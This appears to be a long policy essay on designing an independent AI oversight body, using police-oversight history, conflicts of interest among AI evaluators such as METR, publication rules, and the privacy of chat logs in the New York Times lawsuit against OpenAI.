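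Bass (2026) makes a much stronger accusation: that Good Ventures, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of the organisations around METR, and that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic. These are allegations on social media, though Bass calls them an audit, and his statement that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong in any ordinary sense. A donor's shares are a weaker influence than a salary, but they could still matter if one donor provided most of an evaluator's income. Evaluators should therefore publish what share of their money comes from people or foundations with large stakes in the companies they assess.

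**Future jobs.** A police officer seconded to investigate the police has an incentive to be lenient, because they will soon work with the police again. AI evaluators have a similar incentive when they hope to work for a developer. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), one of the people who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The prospect of a job may be more tempting than any payment to the evaluator's organisation, because it benefits the person who writes the findings.

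**Social circles.** In 2011, Northern Ireland's criminal justice inspectorate examined the police ombudsman's office after allegations that it had become too close to the police. One concern was that the office had assigned former and seconded police officers to cases where they might be biased. The ombudsman resigned shortly after the report, and its author eventually replaced him.

In AI the ties are often personal. SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated someone they were auditing. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said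 that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a fair answer about the investigation, but it doesn't cover METR's later agreement to work inside OpenAI. The obvious precaution would be for this investigator to stay out of that work.

Legislators can also take away an overseer's powers. Florida's 2024 law stops cities and counties from running their own investigations of complaints against law enforcement officers. A sheriff or chief who dislikes scrutiny can appoint a friendly board or have none. Tennessee's 2023 law ended the investigations that Nashville's voters had approved. It allows only advisory committees, whose members the mayor appoints and the council confirms, and they must pass complaints to the police department's internal affairs unit.

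The threat of a law like these can capture a board, though the laws themselves didn't. Prenzler identified an agency's need to survive as a source of capture, since a board may avoid its most important cases if it expects legislators to punish it. AI companies can apply this pressure too. In late 2025, a political group with funding from OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz chose Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target, and other legislators will have noticed.

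### The evaluators' own rules

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a network of twelve evaluation organisations. It asks AI companies to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
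- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redactions are temporary and only for a few specified reasons.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
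- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

These conditions address several kinds of dependence, especially the fourth, which is meant to ensure that a reviewer can bear the consequences of an honest bad review. The first would also exclude some evaluators that companies now use. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. In October it named the consulting firm Accenture as one of them, although the two companies had announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so it might meet Anthropic's test, but it would probably violate the forum's ban on other significant business.

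The forum's letter cites AEF-1 as an example of a formal standard with such conditions. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published the standard in December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to it. The organisations whose independence is in question therefore helped write the test. By contrast, the medical journals' conflict rules that Bak-Coleman proposes as a model come from a committee of editors, not from the researchers who must make the disclosures.

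Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 runs to about nineteen pages but barely uses the existing research on conflicts of interest. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. METR could therefore answer "No" about the assessment in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The question also misses recent employment. Bak-Coleman's example is a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. He notes that the journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

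METR reported the job talks on its own disclosure page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so they are less hidden than they might sound. But readers know about them because METR was candid. A less scrupulous evaluator could complete the same checklist truthfully without mentioning such talks.

He also thinks the standard is too lenient about competitors. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so, although it requires the evaluator to disclose any shares a rival holds in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, rather than too lenient as in ordinary capture, or Anthropic might learn OpenAI's secrets.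 The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule.

Bak-Coleman's other complaints concern relatives, friends and donors. In one of his invented examples, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing the company. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this.

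In reply, METR says it takes no money from the laboratories, and people in the field say some personal ties are unavoidable because the field is so small. The forum acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that companies and evaluators have much more work to do. The field's size explains why conflicts are common, but it is also a reason to manage them more carefully, and evaluators should still disclose which companies pay them.

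METR's internal policy has a better test than the AEF-1 question. As quoted by Bak-Coleman, it asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if a staff member's conflict were fully published. Many reasonable outsiders probably would if the staff member were in job talks with the company under assessment. But METR applies the test to itself. An AI oversight body should let someone outside the investigation decide, publish the answer, and ask about the past four years, pending job offers, close relatives and major donors.

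### What if the evaluators are biased against the industry?

Some critics have the opposite worry. Curi reports that people have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its donors and members consider AI a threat to human survival. Bass describes an "ideological monoculture" in which the same donors fund both alarming journalism about AI and the evaluators who would police AI. He says METR wants Anthropic to prosper and the public to fear AI.

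Police unions often make a similar complaint, that civilian boards attract activists who have already decided that officers are guilty. The worry is reasonable, because people who volunteer to oversee an organisation tend to have strong opinions about it. Newark's original ordinance gave most board seats to people from community and civil rights groups. An evaluator who has spent ten years warning about dangerous AI might read an ambiguous transcript as a sign of danger, just as a former police officer might read an ambiguous video as self-defence.

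METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. These findings don't fit well with accusations that the evaluator wants to frighten people or protect the company's share price. A smaller bias in either direction is still possible, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking how METR interpreted much of the evidence.

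To limit this kind of bias, the body could require evaluators to write down, before they read the logs, what they would regard as evidence of a serious problem and what would reassure them. It could also give a sample of ambiguous transcripts to people with different views about AI risk, without telling them how the others had judged each one. If they mostly agreed, readers could have more confidence in the findings, and if they didn't, the report should include the disagreement.

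According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies, and the White House favours having the industry find ways to police itself. Self-policing would not solve this problem, because a company's own staff are at least as close to it as evaluators who share its offices. Elon Musk has suggested that laboratories in the United States and China review one another's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would have an interest in finding them and in learning each other's secrets.

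### Which remedies block which kind of capture?

No single remedy deals with all these kinds of dependence, and some make another problem worse.

| Remedy | What it mainly blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Fear of losing the next invitation | Dependence on company expertise |
| Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Abolition of the whole body |
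| Several appointing authorities | Control by one politician or by the industry | Members who all come from the same circle |
| Compulsory levy on companies | Dependence on gifts and donors | Lobbying over the size of the levy |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job with the company | Friendships; harder recruitment |
| Rotation | Loyalty that grows through daily contact | Loss of knowledge about the company's systems |
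| Several evaluators | One group's blind spots and prejudices | Biases that all the groups share |
| Seats for affected users | Insiders' shared assumptions | Members' reliance on staff for technical advice |

Rosenthal reports that only one of the six Canadian agencies, Manitoba's, requires a reason to remove its director. South Africa's experience shows why protection from dismissal matters. Its police minister suspended the head of the police watchdog, Robert McBride, in 2015. The following year, the Constitutional Court held that the minister could not have the power to remove the watchdog's head without parliamentary oversight. A US federal body might not be able to get the same protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. The safeguard may be easier to establish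 in a state or outside the United States.

The body's funding should be compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small. A shared fund would stop a company from paying its own evaluator directly. However, the article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, should start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money. Companies that control a fund together could still withhold money from an evaluator they all dislike. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would put accreditation and funding in one independent clearinghouse, which makes it harder for companies to influence the choice of evaluator but gives the clearinghouse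 a lot of power. A levy set by law would be safer than voluntary contributions, because companies would owe the money whatever the findings, and whoever collected it would have no role in choosing investigators.

Cooling-off periods and rotation already exist in the professions that AI companies cite as models. Senior US bank examiners generally must wait a year after leaving government before taking a job with a bank they recently supervised. The US nuclear regulator limits its resident inspectors' time at one plant, normally to seven years. Staff who work inside the organizations they oversee do come to identify with them. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor, who found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they worked in.

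Seven years would be far too long at an AI company. An evaluator might reasonably move after eighteen months, with a few months' overlap so their replacement can learn the systems. A one-year ban on taking a job with the company would probably deter some good candidates, because AI salaries are high. The body could make the ban easier to accept by paying people for part of that year. It should also ban job talks during an investigation and require anyone the company approaches to report it.

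Using several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they share the same training, donors and friends, all three could miss it nearly 20% of the time, and a company could still advertise that three organisations had found nothing. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, but the number is little evidence of how independent they are. A security firm, a university laboratory and a consumer group would each have conflicts of interest too, but would be less likely to have the same ones.

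Affected users could provide some of this variety on the board itself. They could decide which kinds of incident deserve an investigation, or whether the body had dropped a case too easily, without reading other people's conversations. Choosing them would be difficult, because more than a billion people use AI and no organisation represents them all. A selection panel like Oakland's could take nominations from consumer, patient and workers' groups, while a lottery might find people who don't already belong to a campaign. The body should pay these members and give them an adviser who doesn't report to its technical staff. Otherwise, they may defer to the experts as the early police commissioners deferred to their chiefs.

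None of this would stop a legislature from abolishing the body or taking away its powers. State legislators in Tennessee and Florida overrode local decisions, so an AI oversight body would be safer if it got its powers from the highest level of government willing to grant them. Legislators could also require an independent review before any reduction in its powers took effect, although a later legislature could repeal that requirement.

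## How much of its work should the body do in public?

Careful appointments and secure funding make capture less likely, but nobody outside the body can tell whether they have worked unless it does some of its work in public. That needn't mean publishing everything. An investigation has five parts, and each can be open or closed:

- the evidence, such as transcripts and witness statements
- the hearing, where people present the evidence and answer questions
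- the deliberation, where members discuss what to conclude
- the decision and the reasons for it
- the response of the organisation under scrutiny

For about thirty years, Berkeley's Police Review Commission did parts of its work in public and other parts in private. The California Court of Appeal's *Berkeley Police Ass'n v. City of Berkeley* (2008) describes the procedure. Three commissioners heard each complaint in public, unless they voted unanimously to close the hearing. They deliberated in private, announced a finding on each allegation, and sent written findings to the complainant, the officer, the city manager and the police chief. Meanwhile, the police ran their own confidential investigation of the same complaint, and the chief decided on any discipline.

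The chief told the court that in his 17 years of experience with internal affairs, neither a chief nor a city manager had ever disciplined an officer because of the commission's findings. Residents could watch the hearings, but they probably couldn't tell how little the hearings affected discipline. The chief's statement became public through the police union's lawsuit to close the hearings.

### California closes the hearings

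The union won because of an earlier case involving a newspaper. In 2003, the publisher of the San Diego Union-Tribune asked a county commission for its file on a deputy sheriff who was appealing dismissal. The sheriff's department had accused the deputy of failing to arrest a domestic violence suspect and of falsely writing in the patrol log that the victim had no injuries. The deputy resigned under a settlement, and the department agreed to strike the dishonesty charge.

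California law made an officer's disciplinary file confidential if the "employing agency" kept it. In *Copley Press, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2006), a publisher argued that this did not cover the files of a county commission that heard disciplinary appeals, because the commission employed no officers. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument. The majority reasoned that the commission was acting as part of the employer when it heard appeals, and doubted that legislators wanted an officer's privacy to depend on whether a county had given that job to an outside body.

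An overseer can be separate from the police and still have no right to publish. In 2003, an appeal court ruled that San Diego's citizen review board could not release its report on a police shooting because the report drew on internal affairs documents. Such a board can use the police files and not publish, or publish a report based on weaker evidence. An AI law could create the same problem if it made company logs confidential along with any "information obtained from" them. The law should explicitly make the body's findings and reasons public, even when the logs behind them are not.

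Officials then closed more than the court had required. A footnote in Copley left open whether hearings had to be private. The Los Angeles Times' *A narrow ruling cuts a broad legal swath* reports that the city's police department closed disciplinary hearings that had long been open. When a lawyer for several deputies objected, the county's civil service commission excluded the lawyers whose job was to monitor the sheriff's investigations. It also took years of minutes off its website, including those about doctors and nurses. Oakland and San Francisco stopped their public hearings too, according to an article on the website of the law firm Rains Lucia Stern St. Phalle & Silver.

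One of the newly closed hearings in Los Angeles concerned Steven Garcia, an officer who had fired ten shots at 13-year-old Devin Brown, killing him. The civilian Police Commission had found the shooting improper. The police disciplinary board contradicted that finding after an entirely secret hearing, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports. The board may have had good reasons, but the public could not judge them from a hearing it was not allowed to see.

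Legislators took twelve years to reverse part of this. Since 2019, a state law has let Californians obtain records of police shootings, serious uses of force, and proven dishonesty or sexual assault. A later law added proven cases of excessive force, biased policing and unlawful arrests. Shortly before the first law took effect, Inglewood's city council authorised the city's police to destroy more than a hundred old files on shootings and other internal investigations. Police unions sued to keep records from before 2019 secret, and mostly lost.

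Most unproven complaints are still confidential, so boards generally can't hold hearings like Berkeley's. The San Diego deputy's file might be secret even now, because the settlement removed the dishonesty charge. If publication depends on the finding, the accused has a good reason to bargain over it. If the body published only "incidents", an AI company might accept a penalty in exchange for having an event classified as an "anomaly".

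Nobody seems to have measured how the closures affected the number of complaints or the findings. Police union officials said public hearings had often given people an advantage before they sued officers, according to another article on Rains Lucia Stern St. Phalle & Silver's website. If so, lawsuits should have become harder to bring after 2006, but there don't appear to be figures that show it.

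### New York opens the files

From the 1970s, section 50-a of New York's Civil Rights Law kept police disciplinary records secret unless the officer consented or a court ordered their release. According to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, departments eventually used the law to withhold body-camera footage and basic data on the use of force.

After Daniel Pantaleo held Eric Garner in a fatal chokehold in 2014, a court ruled that the police could keep the officer's record secret. A leak later revealed seven complaints containing 14 allegations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In Minnesota, where such records were public, people learned soon after George Floyd's death in 2020 that the officer responsible had faced at least a dozen complaints (New York City Bar Association, 2023). That June, New York repealed section 50-a, the law that had kept police disciplinary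 records secret.

News organisations and campaigners published the histories within months. The NYCLU's database covered more than 320,000 complaints, and the city's complaint board later published its own. The police union, the New York City PBA, had opposed repeal partly because it feared for officers' families. It also pointed out, correctly, that overseers could already read the files, but the public also needs some way to judge the overseers. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the disclosures, noting that other states released similar records without evidence of greater danger to officers.

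Publication tells people about a problem, but somebody still has to act on it, and publication alone does not seem to have improved how officers behaved. In *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, Nahra (2025) used an interrupted time series, which compares figures after a change with the trend projected from before it, and found that the repeal did not reduce misconduct. A modest effect would have been hard to detect, because the repeal came during a pandemic and within weeks of enormous protests against the police. But the result fits the evidence from Chicago, where publishing complaint records mainly changed the behaviour of officers who had little recorded misconduct.

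The repeal also led to years of litigation over what it covered. Law360 reports that the New York Post won its legal fees and a ruling that the repeal applied to older records. In 2025, the state's highest court held that departments could not withhold all unproven complaints as a class. An AI disclosure law could avoid some similar lawsuits by specifying whether it covers old records and unproven cases. It should also define its exemptions narrowly, because officials can stretch them, as they did with section 50-a. California and New York already exempt AI incident reports from their public records laws.

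### Ontario publishes the reasons

Ontario's solution was to publish the decision, the reasons for it and a summary of the evidence. The director of its Special Investigations Unit used to send a report on each case to the attorney general, while the public usually got a short news release. In 2015 a Toronto officer shot and killed Andrew Loku, and the director decided not to file charges. After protests, the province released only parts of the report.

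Tulloch's 2017 review recommended that the unit publish its reports, and a 2019 law made this compulsory when the director files no charges. Each report explains what happened, what evidence the unit gathered and the reasons for the director's decision. It leaves out the names of officers and witnesses. When the unit does charge an officer, it names the officer but does not release the evidence before the trial.

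There seems to be no good study of whether this changed how often directors file charges or how officers behave. Published reports do let other people check the reasoning, which news releases seldom allow. They would also suit AI incidents quite well, because they can explain what an agent did wrong without reproducing the user's conversation.

### Does secrecy make people more candid?

Supporters of secrecy often say that people admit mistakes only if they know the admission will stay private. They usually cite aviation. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots and others to report safety problems, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot suspend licences, took over the scheme the following year and has since received about two million reports.

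NASA removes identifying details from confidential aviation reports before adding them to a public database, so the public can see what went wrong but not who made the mistake. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities. People have filed two million reports, which is good evidence that they will use a confidential scheme, though nobody knows how many others chose not to report.

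The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send safety reports and analysis to specialist organisations, and largely prevents courts from obtaining them. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and most of those found it useful. But in 2012, the same office had estimated that staff left 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients out of their hospitals' own incident systems. Staff often had not thought they needed to report the event, and promising them more secrecy would not have fixed that.

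The 2005 law doesn't protect the patient's original medical record. A hospital can keep a nurse's candid account of an error private, but it can't hide the patient's chart by attaching it to that account.

An AI law could follow the same rule. An engineer who volunteers that a monitor nearly failed could get confidentiality and some protection from discipline. The deployment log is more like the chart, because software records it whether or not staff feel safe speaking up. The need for candour is therefore a good reason to protect staff reports, but not to withhold logs from an oversight body or keep that body's findings from the public.

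### Fairness, security and privacy

Fairness is a better argument for some secrecy. A complaint may be false, and many readers will remember the accusation but not the outcome. Ontario's rule on names deals with most of this problem. An AI oversight body could name the company and the model but not the engineers or users, and it could wait to publish until it had reached a finding and the company had replied. A company would still dislike having an unproven case published, but it needs privacy much less than an individual engineer does.

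Some details are also dangerous to publish. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, says that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. Apollo Research, an AI evaluator, says that its research could pose risks if certain parties obtained it, so it limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical.

A security risk usually justifies delaying publication more than it justifies permanent secrecy. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the developer about 90 days to fix it before they publish, and an AI body could do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum wants a time limit on the redaction process and would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Companies could most easily overuse the intellectual property exception. The body could require a new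 justification for those redactions each year, since a secret about last year's model may no longer be worth much to a rival. This reasoning doesn't apply to users' conversations, since medical details that a user disclosed are just as private a year later.

### How much evidence should it publish?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. One reason she gives is that AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with a rival is socially and legally difficult. Publication would also let outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, join the debate about safety standards.

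Cotra's other reason is that if evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether they had investigated well or had been too friendly to the company. This matters even more for an oversight body with legal powers, because a company could not replace it with a better one.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. For example, METR did not publish the prompts or code it used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. She still thinks a careful reader can judge what the report means about as well as she can. That seems a little optimistic, because OpenAI had cut most of the quotations from the agents' reasoning.

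The main disagreement with the companies is about what competitors would learn. Cotra wants competitors to learn enough to copy each other's safety methods, while Anthropic withheld much of METR's best evidence in November because it might help competitors move faster. Each could be right about different evidence. A description of how a company monitors its agents would mostly help others make their own agents safer. Data on how much AI speeds up a company's research is evidence of risk, but it might also show a rival what to try next. The body could ask whether each passage would help someone build a more powerful model or repeat an attack. It should publish passages that would only help readers judge the finding.

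Companies' views of what must stay secret can change quickly. In November, OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict unseen text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the release an excellent sign. Before the end of the month, METR used the data to calculate that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Outsiders could not have done that calculation if OpenAI had shown the record to one evaluator and published only a summary.

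Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. Access doesn't guarantee that the public gets any of those results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini inside a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score was made public.

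Keeping the questions secret made sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass, but that doesn't justify keeping the result secret too. The numerical part of the report was small, so a score might not have meant much, but AVERI could have published it with that warning.

Even with access, an evaluator can produce a report that readers can't interpret. OpenAI says that the most useful evaluation reports specify what claim the evaluation was designed to test. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that also covers the evaluator's level of access, conflicts of interest, pay, time and computing resources. When an oversight body opens a case, it could publish its question and the access it has requested. Readers could then check whether the final report answered that question or an easier one.

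### What can it publish without opening the logs?

The body should publish its own rules first. In 2026 the US government adopted a framework for deciding which frontier models companies may release, but kept most of it secret. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government will not reveal the criteria or even which companies the framework covers, so the framework can't give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

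Deliberations are harder to open to the public, because members need to be able to test a bad idea or change their minds, and they will often be discussing material that they can't publish. But a closed meeting also hides deference to the company. A panel that accepts the company's explanation after five minutes may issue the same one-line decision as a panel that argued for a week. Publishing reasons, votes and dissents would reveal much of the difference without a transcript. The body could also publish how many draft findings it dropped after the company commented.

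Suppose the body has finished investigating the agent that wrongly cancelled hundreds of appointments at a clinic. It could publish a record like this one alongside its report. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the body publishes | Entry for the clinic case |
|---|---|
| Requests for records | 14 made: 11 met in full, 2 narrowed, 1 refused (logs from the calendar tool) |
| Time to answer | Median 6 days; longest 41 days, for the calendar tool's change history |
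| Redactions | 18% of the report: 12% for patients' privacy, 4% for trade secrets, 2% for security |
| Effect of redactions | One trade-secret redaction removed evidence for a main conclusion |
| Decision and reasons | The developer missed a week of warnings that the agent was misreading the calendar |
| Vote | 4 to 1; the dissenting member thought the clinic was mainly at fault |
| Recommendations and replies | 3 made: 2 accepted, 1 rejected because of cost |

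None of this reveals a patient's name or a line of conversation. But a journalist would notice that both the refusal and the longest delay involved the calendar tool, and could ask the developer why. Researchers could compare hundreds of these records to see whether one company took longer than the others or claimed trade secrecy more often.

Publishing only the amount of redaction can mislead readers. The redacted twelve per cent of one report might be patients' names that no reader needs, while a single paragraph removed from another might contain the best evidence. The record therefore needs a separate line on the effect of the redactions.

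Even this record could reveal something sensitive, because a refused request for the logs of an unannounced model would show rivals that the model exists. The body could call the model "an internal system" at first and add the details after its release. It should still count the refusal immediately, or companies would have an incentive to describe everything as unannounced.

The companies' replies may be the most useful thing to publish. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The study counted only responses that a company documented publicly and linked to the finding. Some companies may therefore have fixed problems without saying so,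 and the public can't tell them from companies that did nothing.

AI companies should have to reply in public to the body's recommendations. US law already gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and the board publishes whether it considers the answers acceptable. AI companies would probably need a shorter deadline, because they may replace a model within 90 days. They should be free to reject a recommendation, since the body will sometimes be wrong or ask for something that costs too much. But a developer that rejects a fix as too expensive should say roughly what it would cost, so that a clinic using its model, and the clinic's patients, can judge whether they agree.

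## How can investigators read logs without exposing users?

An oversight body can publish its findings without quoting any conversations, but its staff will still have to read some. OpenAI (2025) told a New York court that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters to a partner, ask about their immigration status and manage their money.

Removing names from logs may not protect users, because what they typed can still identify them. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for academics to study, replacing each customer's name with a number. Within days, two New York Times reporters had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold, but also for "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything". AOL withdrew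 the file, but others had already copied it.

The reporters could identify Arnold because the number linked all her searches, none of which identified her on its own. Specialists call records like AOL's "de-identified" rather than anonymous, because the names have been removed but someone may still be able to work out who the users are.

A single chat can reveal as much as months of searches, because people explain their situation. Suppose a woman asks how to tell her head teacher about her bipolar disorder, and mentions that she teaches the only Latin class in a particular small town. She has identified herself without giving a name. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that "just a little work" can connect much of almost any "anonymized" dataset to real people. The amount of work depends on what else a reader can look up, but it doesn't always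 require technical training, since the reporters who found Arnold were not computer scientists.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

A copyright lawsuit has tested how much de-identification matters in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and several other publishers brought similar cases. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it repeated those articles to users.

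The first dispute was about deletion. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without a court order, so she issued one. Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

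The order overrode users' choices about their own conversations for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with most of them. District Judge Sidney Stein, who was in charge of the case, let it stand in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Perhaps some did, but people have many other reasons to delete chats, such as keeping details about their health private.

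The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended most of OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, including chats that users had deleted, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

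Meanwhile, OpenAI and the publishers had been negotiating over a sample of conversations. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI says it expected to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that these would make up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, but they wanted all 20 million. In a joint letter, News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext".

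Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that she considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the publishers could use the logs. She also thought that chats containing nothing from the publishers' articles might matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

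Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found a weaker privacy interest in conversations that users "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" (quoted in News Plaintiffs, 2026). This distinction seems thin, because people who confide in a chatbot have chosen to tell OpenAI but not a newspaper's lawyers. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. A law on AI logs could require investigators to use the least intrusive method that will answer their question.

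OpenAI had handed over the logs in December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say even this version lacked some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. Redaction can remove evidence an investigator needs while leaving in the details that identify the Latin teacher.

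*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which dated from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected texts. The two sides were due to hold a confidential conference on protecting users' privacy (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*), which users could not follow.

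In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations it should have kept and replaced about a tenth of those they had selected for the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on the request. In early November, both sides were still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide the main question, fair use, without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

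By then, OpenAI was using the sample in its own defence. Its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The irrelevant chats mattered because, with only the chats that OpenAI's search found, the publishers could not have checked how many it had missed or how rare such copying was. But someone can confirm that a dataset contains 20 million conversations without reading them, and can test a search on far fewer. OpenAI had offered to run searches and to supply statistics on how people used ChatGPT. The publishers rejected both offers, and the court gave their lawyers and technical consultants access to the text.

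### A ladder of intrusion

An oversight body could choose among four methods, each revealing more about users than the one before. The table applies them to the clinic whose scheduling agent wrongly cancelled hundreds of appointments.

| Method | What it can answer | What it misses | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | When cancellations rose, and under which model version | Why they rose; anything the company didn't count | The company's counting |
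| Questions the company runs under supervision | How often the agent cancelled an appointment without a request | Failures nobody thought to ask about | The company's account of what it can search |
| De-identified sample in a secure room | How conversations went wrong, including in unexpected ways | Very rare failures; details the redaction removed | Whoever drew and redacted the sample, and the readers |
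| Identified transcripts with special authorisation | What happened to a particular patient | Anything the agent didn't log | The investigators, and whoever authorises them |

Even statistics can expose someone. If a report mentions that one patient at a village clinic asked about an HIV test, the neighbours may guess who it was. Statisticians often hide any count below a minimum such as ten, but this also hides rare failures. Investigators should therefore see the small numbers even if the public does not.

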